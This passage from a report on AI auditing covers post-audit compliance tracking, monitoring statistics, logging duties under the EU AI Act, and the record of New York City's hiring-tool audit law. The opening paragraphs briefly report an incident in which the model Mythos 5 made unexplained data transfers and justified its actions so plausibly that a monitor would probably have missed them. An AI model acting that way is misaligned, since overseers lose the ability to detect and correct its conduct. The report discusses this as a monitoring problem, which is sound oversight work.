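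But sampling finds a problem only after users have encountered it, and it often misses rare ones. A random sample of 3,000 conversations has only a 3% chance of including a fault that occurs once in 100,000. Sampling also can't be used on a model that has no users yet. Steinhardt's objection shows that sampling alone is not enough, particularly for faults that could do great harm the first time they occur. The objection doesn't apply to using samples to check whether test results hold in practice, which is where Chiodo's case is strongest.

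Reviewers must also be able to recognise a fault in the sample they read. Järviniemi and colleagues note that one of Anthropic's automated monitors would probably have missed an earlier incident involving Mythos 5, because the model's faulty reasoning made its actions look justified. A reviewer who reads only the model's account could make the same mistake. Reviewers can check that account against records that the model does not write, such as the data transfers that alerted UK AISI's security team.

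## How is compliance tracked after the audit?

An audit's conclusion covers a system as it was during a past period. *Compliance tracking* means continuing to collect evidence that the system still meets its criteria. The company that runs the system usually does this, and an auditor occasionally checks whether its records are reliable.

### Why an audit result expires

Suppose an auditor clears the screening tool in January. Men's scores average 62 out of 100 and women's average 60, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 10. The pass mark is 60, so the tool passes 58% of men and 50% of women, an impact ratio of 0.86. In March the employer receives more applications than it can handle and raises the pass mark to 75. The tool now passes 9.7% of men and 6.7% of women, so the ratio falls to 0.69, below the 80% required by the employer's policy, even though the model hasn't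 changed.

Audit results can go out of date because of *configuration drift*, a change in the settings or software around a model. For example, a chatbot's developer may rewrite its standing instructions, loosen a filter or connect it to a new tool. Results can also go out of date for other reasons. With a hiring tool, the vendor may release a new version of the model, or applicants may start sending scans instead of typed forms. Recruiters may also come to trust the tool after a few good months and stop reading the applications it rejects.

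Brundage and colleagues would tie a certificate to the conditions under which the audit's findings hold. If a condition changes materially, the certifier would flag or downgrade the certificate until someone has reviewed the change. For the screening tool, the conditions might be that it runs version 4.2 of the model, uses a pass mark between 55 and 65, and receives no more than 10% of applications as scans. Information security and aviation already have such rules.

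Deciding which changes are material is difficult. Brundage and colleagues note that AI has no agreed equivalent of the thresholds accountants use, and they warn auditors not to overreact. A vendor that corrects a spelling mistake on a screen shouldn't need a new audit. But if each of ten updates lowers the impact ratio by 0.01, none of them looks important on its own, yet together they lower it from 0.86 to 0.76. The vendor should therefore compare each new version with the audited one as well as with the version before it.

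How often to check something depends on how fast it changes. Brundage and colleagues suggest closely reviewing governance, safety culture and security once or twice a year. A release, a training run or a serious incident would each prompt a separate review. Software would continuously monitor settings, users' behaviour and anything else that can change overnight.

### What to monitor

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) held three workshops on monitoring in 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) draws six categories of monitoring from this work. The right-hand column shows how they apply to the screening tool.

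| Category | NIST's question | What the employer might track |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | How often recruiters disagree with the scores |
| Operational | Is the service consistent? | Applications lost or scored late |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Time recruiters spend on each application |
| Security | Is it safe from attack and misuse? | Hidden text in applications meant to raise the score |
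| Compliance | Does it follow the relevant rules? | Impact ratios, and approvals for changes |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Whether many employers' tools reject the same people |

Rao and colleagues acknowledge that the categories overlap. Compliance overlaps most, because checking a rule about accuracy requires functionality data and checking a rule about human oversight requires data on recruiters. Compliance was also one of the two categories discussed least in the workshops and the literature. When people raised it, they mostly wanted to know what to monitor and said less about how to monitor it.

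Monitoring provides evidence for the next audit and shows when the results of the last one may no longer hold. Unlike an audit, it does not produce a verdict.

### The parts of a tracking system

A tracking system starts with an inventory of every AI system in use, including its version, settings, supplier and purpose. A complete inventory can be hard to make because, as Rao and colleagues report, staff may use AI services through personal accounts even when their employer provides approved ones. An auditor can look for gaps by comparing the inventory with software invoices and network records.

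The next part is a table with a row for each requirement. A row for the screening tool, turned on its side, might look like this:

| Column | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requirement | The employer's policy that every group's pass rate is at least 80% of the highest group's |
| Control | Two named managers must approve any change to the pass mark or model version |
| Metric | Impact ratio by sex and by ethnicity, for each kind of job |
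| Tolerance | 0.80 over the past 52 weeks |
| Evidence source | The log of scores and decisions, matched with applicants' answers on a separate equality form |
| Owner | The head of recruitment, who can suspend the tool |

The control is meant to prevent a violation, and the metric shows whether it did. If both managers approved the March change and the ratio still fell to 0.69, staff followed the control but it was inadequate. It should have required the managers to see a forecast of the new ratio before approving the change.

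The evidence depends on logs that nobody can alter undetected. Software can give each entry a short code calculated from that entry and the previous code. If someone later edits an entry, the codes from that point on stop matching. The company also sends its newest code to the auditor each day, because otherwise it could edit an entry and recalculate the codes. This method detects edits but not decisions that the software never logged. To find those, the auditor needs to compare the log with an outside count, such as the number of applications submitted through the employer's website.

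The owner of a row gets an alarm when a metric moves or someone changes a setting without approval. The owner needs a plan for responding, and one participant in NIST's workshops said it was unclear how to respond. When an alarm or complaint is justified, the company writes an incident record. The record should include what happened, which version and settings were running, whom it affected, how the company found out and what it did in response. Rao and colleagues found no standard for such reports, and each public incident database uses its own criteria.

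The last part is a list of events that require a new audit, agreed in advance. For the screening tool, it might include:

- a new version that changes the decision on more than 1% of a fixed set of stored applications;
- a pass mark, type of job or share of scanned applications outside the range the auditor covered;
- an incident that the company traces to the tool itself;
- a change in the law or in the employer's policy;
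- the passing of twelve months since the last audit.

The 1% figure is a judgement, and the company and auditor should settle it before either knows what the next version will do.

### False alarms and slow changes

Suppose the employer tests the impact ratio every week, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. If the tests are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is 1 − 0.95^52, or about 93%. This one metric would produce two or three false alarms a year on average, and a table with 20 rows would produce about one a week. Staff who investigate a false alarm every week will soon stop taking alarms seriously.

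Raising an alarm whenever the weekly ratio falls below 0.80 would be worse. At an employer with 400 applicants a week, half of them women, the ratio would vary by chance with a standard deviation of about 0.08. Even if the true ratio stayed at 0.86, the weekly figure would fall below 0.80 about 23% of the time.

The employer could lower the alarm level to 0.64, which the ratio would fall below by chance about once every six and a half years. But if the true ratio then fell to 0.78 and stayed there, the alarm would take about 25 weeks on average to sound. A weekly test uses only that week's data, so it is bad at detecting a small, lasting change.

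*Change detection* methods combine the weeks. One of the oldest, the cumulative sum, keeps a running total:

new total = old total + (0.86 − this week's ratio) / 0.08 − 0.5

If the total falls below zero, the employer resets it to zero. A week at the usual 0.86 lowers the total by 0.5, and a week at 0.78 raises it by 0.5. The alarm sounds when the total reaches 4. This method also gives a false alarm about once in six and a half years, but it detects the fall to 0.78 in about eight weeks on average. An e-process could instead limit the chance of any false alarm over the whole period, however often the employer checked.

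An alarm of this kind means that the ratio has probably changed, but not necessarily that the tool violates the tolerance. If the true ratio were 0.78, the employer would need about 23,000 applicants, more than a year's supply, for a 95% confidence interval to fall entirely below 0.80. Looking for the cause is much quicker. The employer can check which settings changed around that time, then run the audited version and the current one on the same stored applications. If both versions make the same decisions, the change is probably in the applicants or in how staff use the tool.

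The choice of baseline also matters. Many applicants may be new graduates every June, and the ratio may shift for that reason alone. Comparing June with the previous June avoids some false alarms, but it could hide a fault that was already present the year before.

### When outcomes arrive late or never

Accuracy is harder to track than the impact ratio because it requires *labels*, which are records of what the right decision would have been. Rao and colleagues list missing labels among the main barriers to monitoring, because labels may be late, expensive or unavailable.

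If the employer can judge new staff only after six months, a faulty update could affect 10,400 applicants before the first performance results arrive. Those results would also cover only the people the employer hired, so it couldn't use them to identify applicants whom the tool wrongly rejected.

One remedy is to monitor the inputs, which doesn't require labels. In the earlier example, the tool misjudged 4% of typed applications and 20% of scans. If the share of scans rises from 5% to 40%, the employer will receive about 160 scans a week instead of 20 and can notice the change long before anyone measures the extra errors. But this misses cases where the inputs stay the same while the right answers change. If a warehouse installs new machinery, for example, similar applications may keep arriving even though the job now needs different skills.

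The employer can also create labels by having recruiters judge a random sample of rejected applications without seeing the scores. This takes staff time and the labels will reflect any recruiter bias, but it covers the people missing from the performance records.

Vadlamani and colleagues propose a method they call risk control for acting on such incomplete evidence. They treat each requirement as a constraint, estimate the risk that the system is violating it, and intervene when the risk passes an acceptable level. Suppose the employer will accept up to 5% of rejections being wrong. Each month, recruiters re-examine 200 rejected applications chosen at random. If they find four mistakes, the measured rate is 2%, and the employer can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 4.5%, so the tool keeps running. If they find six, the measured rate is only 3%, but the upper limit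 is about 5.8%, so the employer has people check every rejection until it finds the cause.

This puts the burden of proof on the system, which suits decisions that can harm people. It also means an employer with little data has to intervene more often. Because the employer repeats the calculation every month, the limits have to be wider than in this example.

In a position paper with no new experiments, Vadlamani and colleagues stress that many requirements, especially on safety, have no agreed specification to monitor. They add that a company often has to correct a deployed system before it can fully retrain it. It is therefore worth preparing an intervention that staff can start the same day, such as sending rejections to a person for review.

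### What developers record

All of these methods need the right logs. In *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications*, Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues (2025) examined 85 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. Each used at least one of 20 libraries for fairness, privacy, explainability or security, so the developers had already shown some interest in these properties.

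The researchers extracted 2,937 relevant logging statements, the lines of code that tell a program to record something, and classified a random sample of 340. Of these, 73.2% recorded no metric, only general messages such as those used to find bugs. Another 14.1% recorded training settings, 5.0% recorded performance measures such as accuracy, and 4.4% recorded model weights. The researchers could not classify the remaining 3.2%. They found no statement that recorded a metric of fairness, privacy or explainability.

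Some developers did calculate these metrics. In one credit-risk project, they saved fairness results in a separate spreadsheet. An auditor might never learn that such a file exists, and it might not identify the version of the model that the results describe.

Foalem and colleagues then drew up a list of what programs should log for auditors:

- for performance, the training settings and accuracy;
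- for fairness, the make-up of the training data and the gaps between groups;
- for explainability, how much each input contributed to a decision;
- for privacy, the strength of any mathematical guarantee;
- for security, the encryption method and how long it takes.

A survey sent to 2,735 contributors to the projects received 22 replies. All but one respondent agreed that logging for fairness was vital to auditing, yet none of the 22 said they recorded measures of whether similar individuals receive similar treatment. One said that their logging did not support responsible AI at all "because the top-down commitment is missing".

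With a reply rate of 0.8%, the survey is weak evidence about developers in general. The code is better evidence, but it comes from public projects, and a bank's or employer's live system may keep different records. The proposed list is also incomplete, because an auditor needs the individual decisions, each with its time, model version, pass mark and type of job. If a log contains only "impact ratio 0.86", the auditor cannot recompute the figure or see whether someone pooled two kinds of job to get it.

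Detailed logs hold personal data, and Rao and colleagues note that companies may be unable to share activity logs legally without people's consent. The employer can reduce the privacy risk by storing names and equality forms separately from the decisions and giving the auditor only coded records.

### Logging and monitoring under the EU AI Act

The AI Act's logging rule, reprinted in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help people identify risks and substantial modifications, and help both the provider (here, the vendor) and the deployer (the employer) monitor the system.

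The Act sets minimum log contents only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. These systems must record when each use started and ended, which database was searched, which input produced a match, and who verified the result. A vendor of hiring software has to work out which events are relevant.

Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months unless other law provides otherwise. A vendor that kept them for only six months would have deleted half the year's logs before an annual audit, though it would struggle to argue that this period suited a tool audited every year.

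Providers must also run a *post-market monitoring* system, based on a written plan, to collect and analyse data on how a product performs in use. The original Act required the European Commission to issue a binding template for the plan. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, which amended the Act in July 2026, replaced that requirement with guidance and a voluntary template, due by September 2, 2027. Companies can adapt their plans to their own products, but auditors will find the plans harder to compare.

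The same amendment postponed the main duties for high-risk systems, including logging:

| Type of system | Date |
|---|---|
| Systems for the uses listed in Annex III, such as employment, education and credit | December 2, 2027 |
| Systems covered by the product safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Systems already on the market before the relevant date | Only after a significant change in design |
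| Systems already on the market and intended for public authorities | August 2, 2030 at the latest |

The National Law Review confirms that employment tools fall under the first date. The amendment did not postpone the article on post-market monitoring, which is in another chapter and keeps the general start date of August 2, 2026. But that article binds only providers of high-risk systems, and the rules that define those systems were postponed, so it is unlikely to affect the screening tool before December 2027.

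The exemption for older systems makes version records important. If a vendor sells the first copy of a tool in November 2027, it can keep selling the same model without meeting the new duties, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. An authority that suspects a significant change will need to compare versions, but the Act doesn't require an exempt vendor to keep the logs that would help. The exemption also gives vendors a reason to describe every update as minor.

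For systems the Act does cover, what it calls a *substantial modification* is a useful trigger for a new audit. This is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose. Raising the pass mark to 75 could qualify if the vendor had assessed only marks between 55 and 65. A vendor could avoid a new audit for such a change by assessing a wide range at the start, which would be good if the assessment were thorough.

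The amendment also removes an obstacle to measuring bias. Data protection law restricts the use of data such as ethnicity, and the original Act made an exception only for providers of high-risk systems. Subject to safeguards, the exception now also covers deployers and other AI systems where the data are strictly necessary for finding and correcting bias. An employer can therefore have a legal basis for calculating the ratios in its own table.

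### Does tracking reward paperwork?

A vendor could fill in every row of its table, name an owner for each and still sell a tool that mistreats applicants in a way no row covers. Brundage and colleagues worry that auditing could become a "checkbox exercise". Participants in NIST's workshops pointed to two ways this can happen. One is Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people are under pressure to improve it. A manager whose bonus depends on having few alarms may raise the alarm level. The other is the streetlight effect, in which people look where data are easy to find. A company may count completed training courses because wrongly rejected applicants are hard to count. One participant asked how anyone could trust companies' internal compliance monitoring when compliance failures are so common.

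Defenders of record-keeping reply that records make failures traceable. Suppose an applicant complains in October about a rejection in March. The employer can use good logs to find that version 4.3 of the system misread the dates in one file format, identify the other 212 people affected and reconsider their applications. It can also establish who approved that version and which test results they had seen. An employer without logs would have little chance of finding the cause or the other people affected.

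This is a strong argument for keeping logs, but it applies only after someone has noticed a failure. It doesn't answer the objection to judging a tracking system by how complete its records are. An auditor can instead test whether the system works, for example by arranging an unapproved change to the pass mark in a copy of the system and timing how long the owner takes to respond. The auditor can also check the incident records to see who caught each problem. If the company's own alarms caught 2 of its last 20 incidents and outsiders reported the other 18, the tracking is failing, even if its records are complete.

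Companies also have a reason to keep poor records, since a good log can become evidence against them. Participants told NIST that companies have little incentive to report incidents. Voluntary tracking is therefore likely to be weakest where failures would be most embarrassing. This is an argument for setting the minimum contents of logs by law, as the AI Act does for remote identification.

### Agents that take many actions

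The screening tool makes one decision per applicant, but an AI agent might take 200 actions to fill one vacancy, such as reading applications, looking up references, writing to applicants and booking interviews. If each action has a 1 in 1,000 chance of breaking a rule, and the actions are independent, the chance of at least one violation per vacancy is 1 − 0.999^200, or about 18%. Reporting that 99.9% of actions complied would be accurate but misleading, so the tolerance should apply to whole tasks.

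Some violations appear only when an auditor looks at several actions together. An agent may have permission to read an applicant's health information to arrange wheelchair access, and permission to write notes for interviewers. If it copied the health information into the notes, an auditor who checked each permission separately would find nothing wrong. The log therefore has to link all the actions in a task and record the instruction, model version, tool used and result for each action. Reviewers should sample whole tasks for the same reason.

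Such logs are difficult to assemble. Rao and colleagues describe systems whose parts run on different machines with separate records, where communication delays prevent anyone from capturing the state of every agent at the same moment. Standard identifiers, which would show which agent took an action, are still immature. The tools and other agents that an agent relies on may also change without notice. According to the text on Springlex, the AI Act covers part of this problem by requiring post-market monitoring to analyse, where relevant, how a system interacts with other AI systems.

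Cost is another obstacle. Workshop participants singled out long agent tasks as expensive to monitor. Rao and colleagues also cite a prediction that developers may have to use slightly weaker models or spend more on computing so that people can still follow what agents do, a tradeoff called a "monitorability tax".

Weekly statistics come too late for actions that nobody can undo. An agent could send 300 rejection emails in a minute, so the employer needs a control that applies before they are sent, such as a rule that the agent may draft rejections but needs a person's approval to send more than ten. The agent must also be unable to edit or delete its own log. Otherwise, an agent with permission to delete old files could erase the evidence without anyone intending it.

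## What have legally required audits achieved so far?

New York City's hiring law, Local Law 144, was the first to create a system of third-party audits for AI, according to Groves, Metcalf and colleagues in *Auditing Work* (2024). It took effect in July 2023, and researchers, auditors and a state watchdog have since found faults in what the audits measure, which employers the law reaches, and how the city enforces it. These faults need different remedies, since better statistics won't help if an employer never commissions an audit.

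### What New York City requires

An employer may use an automated tool for hiring or promotion only if an independent auditor has given it a "bias audit" within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates who live in the city about the tool at least ten business days before using it. Fines range from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. The law places these duties on employers rather than vendors, mainly because the city has little power over vendors based elsewhere.

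The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) requires the auditor to calculate impact ratios for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two. The auditor uses selection rates or, for tools that give scores, the share of each group scoring above the median. The published summary must also state how many people the auditor left out because their sex or race was unknown. The auditor cannot have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and cannot work for the employer or vendor or have a significant financial interest in either.

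In one of the city's examples, an employer uses a tool to score applicants for "culture fit". Only 3 of 12 Asian women score above the median, compared with 12 of 16 Hispanic men, which gives an impact ratio of 0.33. The law sets no minimum ratio, so the employer can keep using the tool. Other laws against discrimination still apply, but other agencies enforce them.

### Who decides whether a tool is covered

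An employer needs an audit only if the tool "substantially assists or replaces" human judgement. The city's rules define this as relying on the tool's output alone, giving it more weight than any other criterion, or using it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

An employer that gives the screening tool's score a weight of 40%, an interview 35% and a work sample 25% needs an audit. If it swaps the first two weights, the interview counts for more than the score and the employer no longer needs one, although the tool still affects who gets the job. Employers decide for themselves whether they need an audit, and job seekers have no formal way to challenge that decision. Groves and colleagues found that vendors had lobbied for a narrow definition, while civil society groups warned that employers would use the "substantially assist" test to declare themselves exempt.

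In *Null Compliance*, Wright and colleagues (2024) tried to find out how many employers were complying. In October and November 2023, they had 155 Cornell University students act as job seekers and search the websites of 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices about the use of a tool. Of the 267 employers that were advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published a report and 12 a notice.

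These numbers don't show how many employers broke the law, because a missing report does not prove a violation. The employer may not use such a tool, may have decided that its tool is exempt, may be waiting for an auditor, or may never have heard of the law. It may also have put the report somewhere hard to find, or commissioned an audit and hidden the result. A missing notice is even weaker evidence, because employers may send notices by email or post, and the students would not have received these since they did not apply for any jobs. Wright and colleagues use the term *null compliance* for this situation, in which outsiders can count the employers that publish reports but cannot tell which of the others are breaking the law.

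The compliance rate is unknown because it is unclear how many of the 391 employers used a tool that the law covers. The 18 reports would mean that 90% had published if 20 employers used such a tool, but only 9% if 200 did. When Wright and colleagues emailed employers to check for anything they had missed, 26 replied, and 23 of those said the law did not apply to them. The emails also turned up two audit reports.

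The sample was mostly companies that hire Cornell graduates, and the search took place only a few months after the law took effect, but a longer search had a similar result. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours over about 18 months looking for every published audit and found 44 reports from 31 organisations. About 2% of Fortune 500 companies had one, although an industry report estimates that more than 98% use software to track applicants. Much of that software may fall outside the law, so even these figures don't show how many companies are violating it.

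Wright and colleagues would define coverage by a system's purpose, so any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking would need an audit, however much weight the employer says it gives the result. Gerchick and colleagues want employers to register an audit with the enforcing agency before using a covered tool. Registration would be more useful if employers that claim an exemption also had to declare it and give a reason. Outsiders would then know how many employers use these tools, and the agency would have a list of exemptions to check.

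### What the published audits measured

The 44 reports that Gerchick and colleagues collected contained 116 audits, counting each tool and type of job separately. They date from July 2023 to early November 2024. The researchers copied the results into one dataset and checked every entry by hand. Some of the researchers work for the American Civil Liberties Union, which campaigns for civil rights and has criticised the law, but they published their data and code.

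Three-quarters of the reports used *historical data*, meaning records from the tool's real use. Another 16% used *test data*, which the rules allow when there are too few real records, and the researchers couldn't identify the source for the remaining 9%. One auditor's test data was worthless as evidence because the applicants' scores came from a random number generator. Random scores should give every group an impact ratio near 1, whatever the real tool does.

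Historical data can also mislead, because the rules let auditors pool records from several employers. Suppose a vendor pools 10,000 applications, of which 100 come from one employer. That employer could publish the pooled impact ratio of 0.9 even if the ratio in its own hiring were 0.5. Readers usually could not tell how much of the data came from the employer that posted the report. JetBlue, Citizens, Pfizer and Burlington all posted reports on tools from the vendor HireVue, and these seemed to contain results from the same analyses. Pooling may make this legitimate, but a reader could easily assume that each employer's report was based on a separate analysis.

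Gerchick and colleagues found at least one impact ratio below 0.8 in 53% of the audits. All of these low ratios concerned race or combinations of race and sex. Wright and colleagues found only nine ratios below 0.8 among 386, or 2.3%. The first percentage counts audits and the second counts ratios, so the two results conflict less than they seem to. The city's example of a full audit has 23 groups. If each ratio had an independent 2.3% chance of being below 0.8, about 42% of such audits would contain at least one ratio below 0.8.

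Auditors also disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison for the impact ratio, for example when the group with the highest rate was very small. As a result, 54% of the audits contained a ratio above 1, even though the group with the highest rate should have a ratio of 1 and no other group should exceed it.

#### Applicants of unknown race or sex

In 83% of the audits, some applicants' race or sex was unknown, and in several these applicants far outnumbered the rest. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could matter. Suppose a tool selected *s* of the *n* applicants known to belong to a group, and another *x* applicants did not state their group. If all *x* belonged to this group, its true selection rate would lie between these limits:

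*s* / (*n* + *x*) ≤ selection rate ≤ (*s* + *x*) / (*n* + *x*)

The lower limit applies if the tool rejected all *x* of them, and the upper limit if it selected them all. In the city's own example, the tool selects 170 of 390 Black applicants and 412 of 797 white applicants, an impact ratio of 0.84. Another 250 applicants are of unknown race or sex. If all 250 were Black, the selection rate for Black applicants could range from 170/640 to 420/640. With the white rate unchanged, the impact ratio could then range from 0.51 to 1.27.

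Gerchick and colleagues acknowledge that the missing applicants are very unlikely to all belong to one group. If they did, 70% of the ratios in the data could have been below 0.8. That share fell to 28% when the researchers assumed that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others. In the city's example, the same mix would make about 38 of the 250 missing applicants Black. If the tool rejected all 38, the ratio would be 0.77.

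An auditor can narrow the range with information the employer already has. The employer may not know the race of the 250 applicants, but it knows which of them the tool selected. If the tool selected 110 and rejected 140, the worst case is that all 140 rejected applicants were Black and none of the 110 selected applicants were. The lower limit then rises from 0.51 to 0.62. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that auditors report the results for people of unknown race or sex, which the law does not require. This would take little work and would show readers when a reassuring ratio depends on missing data.

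#### Auditors' own accounts

Some of these weaknesses begin when the auditor tries to get the data. Groves and colleagues interviewed 17 auditors and other experts between July 2023 and January 2024. The employer has to commission the audit, but the vendor often holds the data, and the law doesn't require vendors to share it. One interviewee described the vendor as the "adversarial" party and had to press it for the records. Others said non-disclosure agreements had blocked their access.

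The rules also leave auditors a lot of freedom. Cen and Alur point out that the rules don't specify how an auditor should access the tool, what evidence to collect or how to interpret it. One auditor told Groves and colleagues that someone acting in bad faith could "very easily pick rows that would give stellar results". The auditor denied doing this, but the remark is evidence that the rules permit cherry-picking.

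Interviewees also described auditors guessing applicants' race and sex from their names, although the rules forbid it. One client had no data on gender, so it assumed that half its applicants were men because about half of the US population is. A ratio calculated from guesses like these would be meaningless even if the formula were perfect. Another client thought its tool could not be biased because the company did not collect data on ethnicity or gender.

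The interviewees disagreed about what independence requires. Some sold advice on fixing the tool along with the audit, while a few thought an auditor should give no advice at all. Groves and colleagues also heard of employers that used another of their own departments as the "independent" auditor, which the city's rules prohibit. The interviews cannot show how common these practices were, because they took place in the law's first months and not every auditor with a published report agreed to take part.

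### Which results reach the public

The published ratios probably make hiring tools look fairer than they are. Several auditors told Wright and colleagues that clients had paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. Some auditors thought many tools on the market, perhaps most, have a ratio below 0.8. The researchers also know of an employer that removed its report before their study began. An archived copy shows ratios below 0.8 for two groups.

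Selective publication can greatly distort the public record. Suppose employers audit 100 tools and 40 have a ratio below 0.8. If employers publish a tenth of those 40 results and half of the other 60, the public sees 4 reports with a low ratio and 30 without. About 12% of the published reports then show a low ratio, compared with 40% of all the audits.

An employer with a bad result has reason to hide it. Publishing it could help applicants or a federal agency bring a discrimination case, while the maximum fine for not publishing is about $547,500 a year for one continuing violation. Wright and colleagues suggest that lawyers may advise clients to break the city's law because doing so is less risky. They also mention a *safe harbour*, which would protect employers from liability for what they disclose. This would encourage publication but could leave applicants with proof of discrimination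 and no remedy, so it would make sense only if the employer also had to fix the problem.

Some results disappeared without any intent to hide them, because employers or auditors often overwrote an old report by posting the new one at the same web address. Gerchick and colleagues found 2024 successors for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. In 86% of audits, they could not find the date when the employer first used the tool, though the law requires it. Without version numbers, they could not tell whether a ratio had changed because the tool had changed. They recommend a public archive run by the city, with a standard machine-readable format.

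### How the city enforced the law

In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller, who audits government agencies, published a review of New York City's enforcement of its AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025. The review called enforcement "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The city had checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, but the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations when they checked the same 32.

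These were potential violations, and one company could account for several. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that they concerned audit quality, auditor independence, data and methods, and public posting. Both write for DCI Consulting Group, which performs such audits and produced the duplicated HireVue results.

Researchers at Cornell and the American Civil Liberties Union had compiled lists of employers with published audits, and the 32 companies came from these lists. The comparison therefore shows that the city was bad at spotting faults in published audits, but it cannot show how many employers had failed to publish one. The city did not use its official workbook for such reviews or consult its own technology office.

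The city mostly waited for complaints. The Comptroller's staff tested this by calling the city's 311 helpline, and 75% of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department that enforces the law. One caller was told to complain to the employer. A low number of complaints is therefore weak evidence that employers comply, especially since applicants may not know that a tool assessed them.

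The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread violations and that limited resources had led it to rely on complaints. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints correctly, consult technical experts and ask employers for demonstrations of their tools. But it declined to investigate why there were so few complaints, to create a process for finding violations without relying on complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations in the report. The first two refusals weaken its defence, because the department will have little evidence of violations if it does not look for them.

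Wright and colleagues say the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. The Comptroller concluded that it has this power but rarely uses it. If the Comptroller is right, the city could enforce the law much better without changing it.

The department has become more ambitious in 2026. According to *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a client alert from the law firm WilmerHale, the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, previously led consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. The department now has a larger budget, more staff and a new research and analytics division, and algorithmic decision-making is one of its priorities. The New York City Council also passed *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026), which orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

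More staff could catch late audits, random test data and auditors who are not independent. But they could not make an employer audit a tool outside the law's definition, or penalise an employer for a ratio of 0.33 when the law sets no minimum. Illinois has addressed the second limit. Since January 1, 2026, its human rights law has prohibited discriminatory uses of AI in employment decisions and required notices, according to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026).

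### Has the law helped applicants?

Nobody can tell from the published audits whether Local Law 144 has reduced discrimination. Researchers don't know how many employers use tools the law covers, and they can't reliably track the same tools from one year to the next.

New York City's law on AI hiring tools has led some employers to avoid them. One company told Wright and colleagues that it has stopped using automated tools for jobs in the city, though it uses them elsewhere. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* also reports employers avoiding the tools, even without enforcement. Avoiding the tools reduces bias from software, but applicants benefit only if the recruiters who replace the software are fairer, and the law does not require anyone to measure whether they are.

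Auditors also told Groves and colleagues that audits helped companies internally. One said an audit had given a client a single document describing its AI system and a shared vocabulary that let staff outside the technical team join discussions about it. These benefits are reasonable for a first attempt, but the auditors who reported them sell the service. Applicants gained little from the disclosures. Students in the Cornell study clicked through an average of 17 to 19 pages in searches that often found nothing, and none of the reports explained the results well enough to help someone decide whether to apply.

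### Audits of large online platforms

The EU's Digital Services Act also requires independent audits of online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. It avoids the problem of null compliance because the European Commission decides which services qualify and publishes the list, so everyone knows which companies owe a report. The audits cover many duties besides those concerning AI, such as complaint handling and advertising. Groves and colleagues expect that these audits may often use methods similar to New York's.

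Article 37 of the Act also requires platforms to give auditors access to relevant data and premises and to answer their questions, whereas auditors in New York may have to bargain with a vendor. It bars fees that depend on the audit's result and auditors who have sold the platform other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months.

These auditors must also give an opinion, which can be positive, positive with comments, or negative. If they cannot reach a conclusion about a duty, they must explain why. Platforms published the first reports in late 2024, and several of the overall opinions were negative. Under the Commission's detailed rules, a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, so it doesn't distinguish a platform that fails one of 80 duties from one that fails 40. Readers need the conclusion on each duty to see the difference.

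A platform that receives anything other than a positive opinion has one month to set out how it will follow the auditor's recommendations, or to justify not following them. New York's law has no such requirement. The Commission can also impose fines, with or without an audit. Its first fine under the Act, €120 million against the social network X in December 2025, came from an investigation opened in December 2023, before the first audits were due. The fine is therefore not evidence that audits lead to penalties.

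The Act does less to solve the problem of measurement. For example, it requires platforms to take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against risks such as harm to elections, but sets no metric or tolerance for judging those measures, so two auditors could reasonably reach different verdicts on the same platform.

### Conformity assessment under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act requires a *conformity assessment* before a company puts a high-risk system on the market. The assessment checks that the system meets the Act's requirements on matters such as data, accuracy, robustness and human oversight. The company does this check itself for most systems outside regulated products, but other systems need a *notified body*, an outside organisation that a national authority has approved to assess products.

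| High-risk system | Who carries out the assessment | Main duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Systems for employment, education, credit and most other uses listed in Annex III | The provider | December 2, 2027 |
| Biometric systems listed in Annex III, such as those that identify people remotely | The provider may do it if it has fully applied recognised EU standards or specifications; otherwise a notified body | December 2, 2027 |
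| AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I, such as medical devices | Whoever the product's own safety law requires, which for riskier products is usually a notified body | August 2, 2028 |

These are the dates set by the amendment of July 2026, so the assessments have no track record comparable to New York's.

The vendor of the screening tool will be able to assess itself. It will have to examine its own quality management system and technical documents, then sign a declaration that the tool complies. This is a first-party audit at best, with the usual weaknesses of internal audits. National authorities can demand the documents and investigate later, but by then the tool may have rejected thousands of people.

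The AI Act's definition of a covered system is harder to avoid than New York's. A provider can argue that a system on the Annex III list is not high-risk because, for example, it performs only a narrow procedural task. But this exception never applies to systems that profile people, which includes using personal data to predict their performance at work. A vendor whose tool ranks applicants by such predictions therefore cannot avoid the Act's high-risk duties by pointing out that employers give more weight to an interview.

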